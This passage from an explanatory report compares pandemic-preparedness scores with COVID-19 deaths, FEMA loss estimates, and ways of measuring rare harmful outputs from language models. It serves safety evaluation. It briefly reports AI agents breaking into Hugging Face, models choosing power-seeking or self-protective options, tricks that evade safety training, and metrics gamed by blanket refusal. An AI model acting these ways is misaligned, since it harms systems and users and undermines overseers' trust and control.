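| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| International norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Overall | 100% | 83.5 | 77.9 | 54.0 |

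The risk environment category covers political stability, the effectiveness of government and other conditions that make a country more or less vulnerable.

The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. The average country scored 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared.

Because the total is an average, a high score in one category can offset a low score in another. A country with 100 in five categories and 0 for rapid response would score 80.8, more than the United Kingdom, although it could do nothing to contain an outbreak.

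### What the scores were meant to predict

Cameron and colleagues presented the index as a measure of a country's capability to prevent and mitigate epidemics and pandemics. They did not forecast deaths or estimate the probability of outbreaks. On 26 February 2020, President Trump cited the United States' first-place ranking to reassure the public. NTI replied in *The United States Must Lead in the Fight Against Coronavirus* that the country's score of 83.5 was a flat "B" and not particularly reassuring.

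In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), the index's developers, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, later stated more clearly that its measures were an inventory of each country's resources and plans, not a model of how it would respond in a crisis. This is a fair description of the questions. But it was still reasonable to compare the scores with what happened, because if countries with a greater capability to mitigate pandemics did no better in one, it would be hard to see what the score measured.

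### The first months of the pandemic

Abbey and colleagues compared 36 mostly wealthy OECD countries as of 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of known cases that had recovered, then added up the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the preparedness index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

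Some of the recovery data were poor, with rates below 1% in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway, and an impossible 124% in New Zealand. Even without recovery in the index, the same five countries, including Spain and Sweden, would still come last. Case counts are a more serious problem. Iceland had the second-highest rank for cases, but it had also tested far more of its population than any other country in the group, so the comparison partly penalised it for its testing.

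Other early studies also found no sign that preparedness helped. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported deaths per million in data up to July 2020. A useful index should correlate negatively with deaths.

### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Reported COVID-19 deaths can make countries with weak health systems look better than they should. Countries that test little and record few causes of death miss many COVID-19 deaths. Poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, and the disease mostly killed old people.

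Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions, for 2020 and 2021. These came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models global health data. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

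$$\mathrm{CMR}_c = \frac{\text{excess deaths}_c}{\sum_i u_i\, p_{i,c}}$$

CMR is the comparative mortality ratio, uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and p is the number of people of that age in country c. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people. The younger one would have 10,000 deaths at American rates but has 20,000, so its ratio is 2. The older one would have 40,000 deaths and has exactly that many, so its ratio is 1. The older country has twice as many deaths but did better once age is taken into account.

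Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11. Afterwards it was −0.39. When Ledesma and colleagues also controlled for income per person, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The strongest correlation, −0.59, was for risk environment, the category with the smallest weight in the 2019 index. (The main analysis used the 2021 edition, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.)

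*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the effects of the two corrections. It estimates the ratio of death rates associated with a 10% increase in the index, 300 days after a country's first case. With reported deaths, the ratio was 1.03. Correcting for missing deaths lowered it to 0.93, and adjusting for age lowered it to 0.90. Only the last result suggests a benefit, and it is borderline because its confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.00, where 1.00 means no effect.

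The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. Abbey and colleagues had made their comparison when the virus had reached some countries much earlier than others.

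### How solid the later result is

The finding of Ledesma and colleagues depends heavily on the choice of excess-death estimates. When estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist replaced IHME's, the effect of five extra points became +0.07 and +0.01 respectively, neither distinguishable from zero. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. These countries often lack reliable death records, so all three groups rely on statistical models there. The apparent benefit of preparedness therefore comes largely from the countries with the least data.

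Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and The Economist rely too much on reported deaths. Postmortem studies in Africa support them, having found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as official counts. Ledesma and colleagues were not neutral, though they did publish the results that went against them. Jennifer Nuzzo co-led the index, three of her co-authors worked at NTI, and two worked at the Gates Foundation, which helped fund the index.

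Wealth is another possible explanation. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoids much of the modelling. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, the relation was not significant in most years. They concluded that the index mainly indicates a country's broader capacity, including its institutions and wealth. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so this does not prove that preparedness has no effect.

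### What one pandemic can show about rare shocks

All of these studies cover many countries but only one pandemic. If a bank's 183 desks all lost money on the same day, a supervisor would learn a lot about that day but little about how the desks would fare in a different crisis. COVID-19 spread through the air and killed mostly old people. A disease that mainly killed children, or spread differently, could reverse the ranking of countries by outcome even if their resilience scores stayed the same.

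The regressions also describe an average relation, which may not hold for a particular country. The United States had the highest score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries studied by Ledesma and colleagues had a lower age-adjusted death ratio. They attributed the US result to policies that differed between states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed public messages. Having a capability did not ensure its use, as was also true of JPMorgan's Comprehensive Risk Measure in 2012.

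Islands are an exception too. New Zealand researchers writing for the Public Health Communication Centre found that the index predicted pandemic outcomes for non-island places. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had some of the lowest death ratios, and geography may explain part of their success.

COVID-19 was also milder than the worst events the index covers. Cameron and colleagues included questions about biological risks that could do lasting damage to human civilisation, and no data exist to test whether a high score would help against them. The Centre also cites a finding that a measure of harm from communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each ten-point rise in the index, but routine vaccination and clinics could produce that result without preparing a country for a new pathogen.

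### Expected annual loss

A score of 83.5 does not correspond to any number of deaths or any probability. The National Risk Index, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the United States, does include an amount of money. It rates every American county for 18 natural hazards, such as floods, earthquakes and wildfires. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes its main component, expected annual loss, as the average economic loss from natural hazards each year. For each hazard,

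$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{exposure} \times \text{annual frequency} \times \text{historic loss ratio}$$

Exposure is the value of the buildings, crops and people in the hazard's path, with harm to people converted into dollars. Annual frequency is the expected number of events a year. The historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that an event typically destroys. FEMA then combines the result with measures of social vulnerability, which raises a county's risk score, and community resilience, which lowers it.

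Multiplying an event's frequency by its size gives a mean, so a frequent small loss and a rare enormous one can have the same expected annual loss. For example, two hypothetical counties each have $10 billion of buildings. One has a minor flood every year. The other has a 0.2% chance each year of an earthquake that destroys half its buildings, and otherwise loses nothing.

| | Flood county | Earthquake county |
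|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Annual frequency | 1 | 0.002 |
| Loss ratio | 0.1% | 50% |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99% VaR over one year | $10 million | 0 |
| 99% ES over one year | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Largest loss in a year | $10 million | $5 billion |

The flood county can pay for its repairs out of taxes. If the earthquake county saved $10 million a year for 30 years, it would have $300 million, or 6% of what it needs to rebuild. It also has a 94% chance of having no earthquake in those 30 years, so judging by its own experience, it would probably seem to face no risk.

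Value-at-risk does even worse than the mean here because it shows no loss for the earthquake county, the more dangerous of the two. Expected shortfall is 100 times as high for the earthquake county as for the flood county, but is still only a fifth of the actual damage.

The average is still useful for some decisions. If strengthening buildings would halve the damage in either county, it would save an average of $5 million a year in each, and a federal agency that pays for disasters nationwide might reasonably value the two projects equally. A county cannot spread its losses this way, and even a national fund has to be able to pay for a $5 billion earthquake in the year it happens.

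### Indicators that show severe losses

One alternative is to state losses by return period. A 100-year loss is the loss a place exceeds in only 1% of years, so it is the same as a one-year VaR at 99% and has the same weakness. The earthquake county's 100-year and 250-year losses are both zero, while its 1,000-year loss is $5 billion. Publishing either ES or losses for several return periods, including very long ones, would reveal the earthquake.

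Another option is to model a particular disaster. FEMA's Hazus software estimates the damage, social effects and loss of services from a chosen earthquake, flood or hurricane. According to GAO, officials in Lewis County, Washington, used it to model a major earthquake and choose structural improvements. Modelling a chosen disaster resembles a bank's stress test and has the same drawback: it doesn't give the scenario a probability. Hazus can also produce averages. In August, FEMA (2026) announced an updated Hazus report on American earthquake risk, whose main result is an average annualised loss.

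GAO found that FEMA has not explained how users should combine Hazus with the National Risk Index. A county could therefore see a modest expected annual loss in the index and not realise that it should also model a severe earthquake.

The National Risk Index is no longer a separate tool. On 15 December 2025 FEMA moved its data into the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, an online map, according to *FEMA Updates National Risk Index and Transitions Data and Functions* (2025), a notice from NACCHO, the association of local health departments. FEMA improved the data at the same time, but its officials told GAO in May 2026 that they had no plans to update it again. GAO asked FEMA to test how much the results depend on its choices of data and method and to publish the findings. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, refused because it did not expect to update the index.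 Errors in the current estimates could therefore go unmeasured and uncorrected.

FEMA also launched a prototype Future Risk Index, which included projected economic losses, in December 2024 and removed it from its website two months later. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the removal because the groups that sued lacked standing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *FEMA Removed Future Risk Index*. The National Risk Index bases its hazard frequencies mostly on historical data, so it can understate hazards that are becoming more common.

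### The case for measuring capacity

Capacity measures have an advantage over all these loss estimates because they do not require knowing the probability of a disaster. There are no loss records for calculating the expected annual loss from an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused with the help of AI. But in 2019 Cameron and colleagues could still establish that no country legally required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous pathogen, and that fewer than 5% of countries oversaw research that could be misused. A government can fix such gaps without agreeing on how likely an attack is, just as UBS could have capped its mortgage holdings without estimating the chance of a housing slump.

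Many capacities also help in more than one kind of crisis. Jang and colleagues found that early detection and risk environment were the two categories most strongly associated with lower excess mortality in 2021, and recommended investing in disease surveillance and public health institutions. Because the categories overlap, the data cannot show how many lives any one investment would save.

A capacity that exists on paper may not work under pressure, and the Economist Intelligence Unit had only published information to work with. When it sent all 195 countries their data to check, only 16 replied. Exercises provide better evidence of whether a capacity works. Cameron and colleagues counted them in the score and recommended that every country run one each year and publish a review. In 2019, 85% of countries showed no evidence that they had completed a simulated biological emergency with the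 WHO in the previous year. An exercise can also produce an estimate of loss if its organisers report how many simulated patients die before the response contains the outbreak, and how many more would die if a laboratory or supply chain failed.

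## Average and worst-case harm rates in language models

Developers usually report a language model's safety as a harm rate, the share of test prompts that lead to harmful output. A typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts and takes one answer to each. Like the count of exceptions in a backtest, the harm rate measures how often something goes wrong but not how badly, so an insulting joke and working instructions for a nerve agent count the same.

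A low harm rate can still mean many harmful answers if a model receives enough queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a test with the billions of queries a model may process every day. The table shows the effect of this difference in scale if real queries resemble the test prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance that 1,000 test answers include no harmful one | Expected harmful answers in a million | Expected harmful answers in a billion |
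|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |

A model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one query in a million produces one harmful answer a day on average. But the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

Safety tests often consist entirely of harmful requests, whereas most real queries are harmless. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the model receives a billion queries a day and one in 10,000 is a harmful request like those in the test. It would then receive 100,000 such requests and could give up to 300 harmful answers a day.

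### Averaging the worst 5% of prompts

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied expected shortfall, also called CVaR, to language models. They gave eleven models, all released in 2024 or 2025, the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, many of which probe for prejudice against particular groups, and collected one answer per prompt from each model. Three other AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, graded every answer without being told which model had written it.

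The graders scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four dimensions of harm: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether the answer is factually sound and honest about uncertainty). The method combines the three graders' scores in a way that leans towards the harshest. If one grader gives 1 and the others give 0, the combined score is 0.78 instead of the ordinary average of 0.33. It then adds up the four dimensions as a "cumulative log-risk":

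$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i)$$

where hᵢ is the combined score on dimension i. (A tiny constant keeps the logarithm finite when a score is 1.) An answer that scores 0.1 on every dimension has a log-risk of 0.42. An answer that scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0 on the others has a log-risk of 2.3, and raising that 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it to 4.6. Scores close to 1 therefore weigh heavily.

The CVaR of a model is its average log-risk on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of the 901. The intervals in the table come from drawing 901 prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the CVaR, 10,000 times over. The last column is the CVaR times 5%, divided by the mean.

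| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% | 95% interval for CVaR | Share of total log-risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 | 30% |
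| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues use Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to show that an average can hide differences in the tail. The means are almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45, but the CVaRs are 3.50 and 3.78. The example is weak because the CVaR gap is 8%, the two intervals overlap, and the gap would be about one standard error if the sampling errors were independent. The errors could partly cancel, since both models answered the same prompts. The paper allows for this with intervals for the differences between models, which separate 44 of the 55 pairs, but it lists no interval for this pair. For a larger gap of 0.45, between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek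 Chat, the interval runs from −0.23 to 1.25, which includes zero.

According to the abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but no two models in the table come close to that. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of by the mean changes the order of only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the mean would have worked nearly as well for choosing among these eleven models.

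The CVaR also shows how harm is distributed within each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a mean about 14 times lower than Llama 3.1 405B, but its CVaR is only five times lower. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk, but only about a fifth of the Llama model's. In this set, the models with the least average harm have the most concentrated harm, so the mean describes their worst answers least well.

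The kind of harm that dominates the tail also varies by model. Epistemic problems account for about a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst-case log-risk, while bias accounts for 44% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A developer could use this breakdown, unlike a single score, to decide what to fix.

Expected shortfall (CVaR) is an average, so it depends on the distances between scores. Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful as an ordering, not as calibrated probabilities of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower CVaR than Qwen3 235B on the log scale (3.87 against 3.90), but a slightly higher one when the same answers are scored from 0 to 1 for the presence of any harm (0.971 against 0.967). VaR avoids this problem because it is a quantile, and stretching the scale leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If severity is only an ordering, VaR is therefore better defined than expected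 shortfall, although it still ignores everything beyond the cut-off. The problem does not arise with money, because the distances between amounts are meaningful.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model generates each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. A test that takes one answer per prompt will usually miss a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 tries.

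Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

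| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tie on single answers but end ten points apart. The last column depends on a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even from a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, because even if all of Olmo's 17.9% were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74% for Llama, unless the judge is much worse at reading that model's answers.

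Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often and drew answers from that version instead. They then corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

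Here k is the number of answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer xᵢ, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten, and that every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model. In 500 answers, the altered model gives about 50 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate of the original model's harm rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

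The example is simple because all the weights are equal. In practice they vary, and if the altered model is too different from the original, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The remedy was to search for an alteration strong enough to produce harmful answers but close enough to the original to keep the weights from becoming too large.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, though it was tested on only 20 questions for each. The comparison is weaker evidence for rare harms. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful one, and the comparison leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling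 found none. The paper also reports estimates as low as five in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

Rewording a request changed the harm rate more than any of this. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 of the requests, none meant to trick the models. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had a harm probability of about one in a million with Phi-4, but its most harmful rewording had a probability of 19%. They also sampled 100 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B on a subset of 100 requests. Of the original requests, 11% produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. Even a precise estimate of the harm probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other prompts that mean the same thing.

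The method requires a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders cannot apply it when companies keep the weights private. No one has shown that it works in long conversations or on models that reason before answering, although the paper sketches how to extend it to both.

An earlier paper, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, compares methods, including importance sampling, for the simpler task of estimating the probability of a rare single-word output. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, built a series of intermediate models between a small open model and a less safe version of it. They measured the harm rate in the models where it was high and extrapolated the trend to the original model. This matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. However, they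 tested only how well each method identified requests that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries, not how accurately it estimated the harm rates. They also tested only one model, and no theory supports the trend, so it could fail for other models.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

Even an exact harm probability for every test prompt would not give the probability for the worst prompt among a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict that worst-case probability with extreme value theory, the method used in an earlier section to extend a loss distribution beyond the worst recorded loss.

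They started from the probability p that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which can be very small but is rarely zero. They converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumed that among the highest-scoring prompts the share S above any score falls along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a harm probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries.

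| Number of queries | Forecast harm probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing here, but the forecast gives a developer a reason to act before release.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, using requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts per substance to forecast how bad the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. On average the forecast was off by 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 powers, or 250-fold, for a simpler method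 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In the example, a 50-fold error in either direction from one in 60 gives a range from one in 3,000 to 83%.

If the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten and the 50-fold average error come from the same set, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a typical factor of more than 2,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute error was less than two percentage points. The method gave too low a figure only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is reassuring because overestimating is better than underestimating in a safety forecast.

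Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, written in advance, because that takes little computation. Angell and colleagues criticise using this in place of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues counted answers of any wording that contained a key term, and the average error was 17 percentage points. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would exceed 50%.

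They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-protective option in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic highlights an average error of 0.05 here, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But forecasting matters most when no prompt in the test made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

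### Later tests of the forecasts

The largest deployment in these experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, since this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature of deep water in a lake from measurements at shallow depths. In many lakes, though, the temperature drops abruptly at a depth that can't be predicted from shallow measurements.

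*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight line. The first is that the true tail is also straight. The forecast is too high if the scores follow a bell curve, because the true tail bends below the line, and too low if they follow a Pareto distribution, because the true tail bends above it.

The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a particular trick that gets around a model's safety training. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of including it, but it is almost certain to appear among 100,000 queries. If the test misses it, the fitted line describes only the other queries and can badly underestimate the worst. A bank with 250 quiet days of data on portfolio B would make the same mistake. The line can also be too low without a deliberate trick, since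 the paper shows ordinary prompts for which the highest scores in deployment lie above it.

Pernice and Aranguri add that the regular pattern may depend more on how harmful a dataset's prompts are than on the model. If so, a line fitted to one dataset may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues tested forecasts for unseen prompts, using their own probability estimates instead of a fitted line, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every request had rewordings in both. The deployment set was also only about twice the size of the test set. A model released to the public would receive many requests that were not in the test set, and far more prompts overall.

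The later evidence so far supports forecasting harm rates for modestly more queries than were tested, if the mix of prompts stays stable. But it does not support a precise figure for a billion queries, especially when some users change their prompts after seeing what the model refuses.

### Approving and training models with a tail measure

Abhishek and colleagues suggest that an organisation choosing a model should set a maximum CVaR and exclude every model above it, whatever its average. With a limit of 4, five of the eleven models pass. If the upper end of the 95% interval must also be below 4, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro pass. The second rule makes uncertainty the developer's responsibility, and the developer can reduce it by paying for a longer test. This rule would be more sensible for approving a model, because with only 45 prompts in the tail, a model can pass the first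 rule by luck.

A limit also gives developers a reason to lower the measured risk without lowering the harm, as JPMorgan's traders had with VaR. The easiest way is to make the model refuse more, because refusals are counted as harmless. A model that refused everything would be useless but would have almost no measured risk. The limit would therefore need a separate test of helpfulness, and prompts that developers had not seen in advance.

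Training a model to reduce a tail measure is harder than ordinary training, which lowers the average penalty over all of the model's answers. Training on expected shortfall would lower the average over, say, the worst 5%, so the other 95% would have no direct influence and the training would be noisier. It also cannot correct a failure that never appears during training. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, a developer who trains on 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An altered model like the one used for importance sampling could supply examples, if its failures resemble those of the original.

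*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* is instead about training AI agents so that people can forecast their rare failures. This training does not rely on the two assumptions behind the straight line. Such forecasts could better inform a decision about release, but the tail would not necessarily be smaller. A developer would still have to decide what forecast failure rate is acceptable.

### The grader, the prompts and the user

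All of these figures depend on a grader, usually another AI model. In the comparison of eleven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were graders and were also graded themselves. Removing either grader changed the CVaR order of 3 of the 55 model pairs, so the overall ranking doesn't depend much on a single grader. But graders can share blind spots, and the study did not check their grades against human judgments.

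The graders' severity scale also has a ceiling, unlike a bank's loss record. Scores run from 1 to 10, so an answer that could help to kill one person and an answer that could help to kill a million might both get a 10. No average of such scores can reflect a heavy tail in the harm itself.

What counts as the worst 5% depends on which prompts the tester chooses. If Abhishek and colleagues had added 901 harmless prompts, the worst 5% would have covered about 90 prompts, nearly all from the original set, and every model's CVaR would have fallen without any change in the models. Their prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns. Differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in log-risk, differences between models accounted for only 14%, and most of the rest was unexplained.

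Even with a perfectly representative sample, 5% would be a very large tail for a widely used model, because it covers 50 million out of every billion queries. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would make up only one in 50,000 of those cases, so it would barely change their average severity unless its own score were enormous. Measuring catastrophic failures would require a much smaller tail, and therefore far more data or a forecast.

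Jones and colleagues propose applying their forecasts to live use, so that a developer could track the highest harm probability among real queries and estimate how long the model can keep running at low risk. This would replace testers' prompts with those of users and reveal new kinds of request as they arrive. But live tracking would not show what happens after the model answers. The same paragraph about a poison may go to a novelist, a worried parent or someone who already has the ingredients, and most people who ask will do nothing dangerous with it. A harm rate counts all three answers equally, but the damage depends on what the reader intends, what else they can find or buy, and whether anyone steps in.

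## What a fall in ordinary AI harm shows about catastrophic harm

Harm rates measured on test prompts don't cover what people do with a model's answers. Other figures are meant to measure harm in the world, including the number of AI incidents, the misuse attempts that companies block, the money people lose to fraud, and the average help that AI gives someone attempting a dangerous task. These figures cover almost only common, limited harms, so low or falling numbers suggest a low risk of catastrophe only if whatever keeps those harms down also makes a catastrophe less likely.

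### How the figures can fall when harm does not

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, takes its cases from news reports. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the database's contents therefore depend on what becomes news. The count can fall because journalists have lost interest in a type of incident that is still common.

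The European Union's AI Act includes a legal duty to report incidents, which should help. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the duty's limits could leave serious cases unreported. It discusses a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two other incidents, from May and June, became known only later. A count made in early July would have missed both, so the most recent months in a series of incident counts tend to look safer than they were.

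Like harm rates, counts also ignore severity. The Hugging Face attack is one incident, and so is a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy.

The number of blocked attempts to misuse a model depends on how many attempts people make and what share of them the company catches. Suppose a company blocks 900 attempts in one year and 450 in the next. If people made 1,000 attempts and then 500, successful misuse fell from 100 to 50. If they made 1,000 attempts in both years, it rose from 100 to 550. The company cannot tell which happened by counting the attempts it blocked, because it does not know how many it missed.

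Fraud losses are measured in money, so they reflect severity, but the total does not show how much AI contributed. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with AI minus the loss in a stated baseline without it. If fraud falls from $10 billion to $9 billion, but better banking security would have cut it to $8 billion without AI, the incremental loss is $1 billion even though the total fell.

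Baselines are hard to establish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents a model of AI-enabled cyber harm whose baseline is an assumed total divided among ten types of attack. The model also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. The paper recommends replacing the baseline with evidence from victim surveys, insurance claims and incident reports, which would improve estimates of ordinary harm. But the model treats additional AI-enabled attacks as a fraction of the baseline, so it would still predict no additional attacks of a type that has never happened.

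### Halving ordinary harm in an invented example

Suppose ordinary AI harm is 100 units a year, and each year has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that adds 50,000 units. A new safety measure halves ordinary harm. The table shows the result if the measure leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, halves it or doubles it.

| | Before | Chance unchanged | Chance halved | Chance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
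| Harm in a typical year | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 150 | 100 | 75 | 150 |
| 99% VaR | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% ES | 5,100 | 5,050 | 2,550 | 10,050 |

If harm in a typical year falls by half and the chance of catastrophe stays the same, mean harm falls by a third and ES by only 1%. VaR also falls by half because the catastrophe lies beyond its 99% cut-off, so it is no more informative about catastrophic risk than harm in a typical year.

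For ordinary harm h and a chance of catastrophe p of at most 1%, the figures follow from

$$\text{mean} = h + 50{,}000\,p, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_{99\%} = h + 5{,}000{,}000\,p$$

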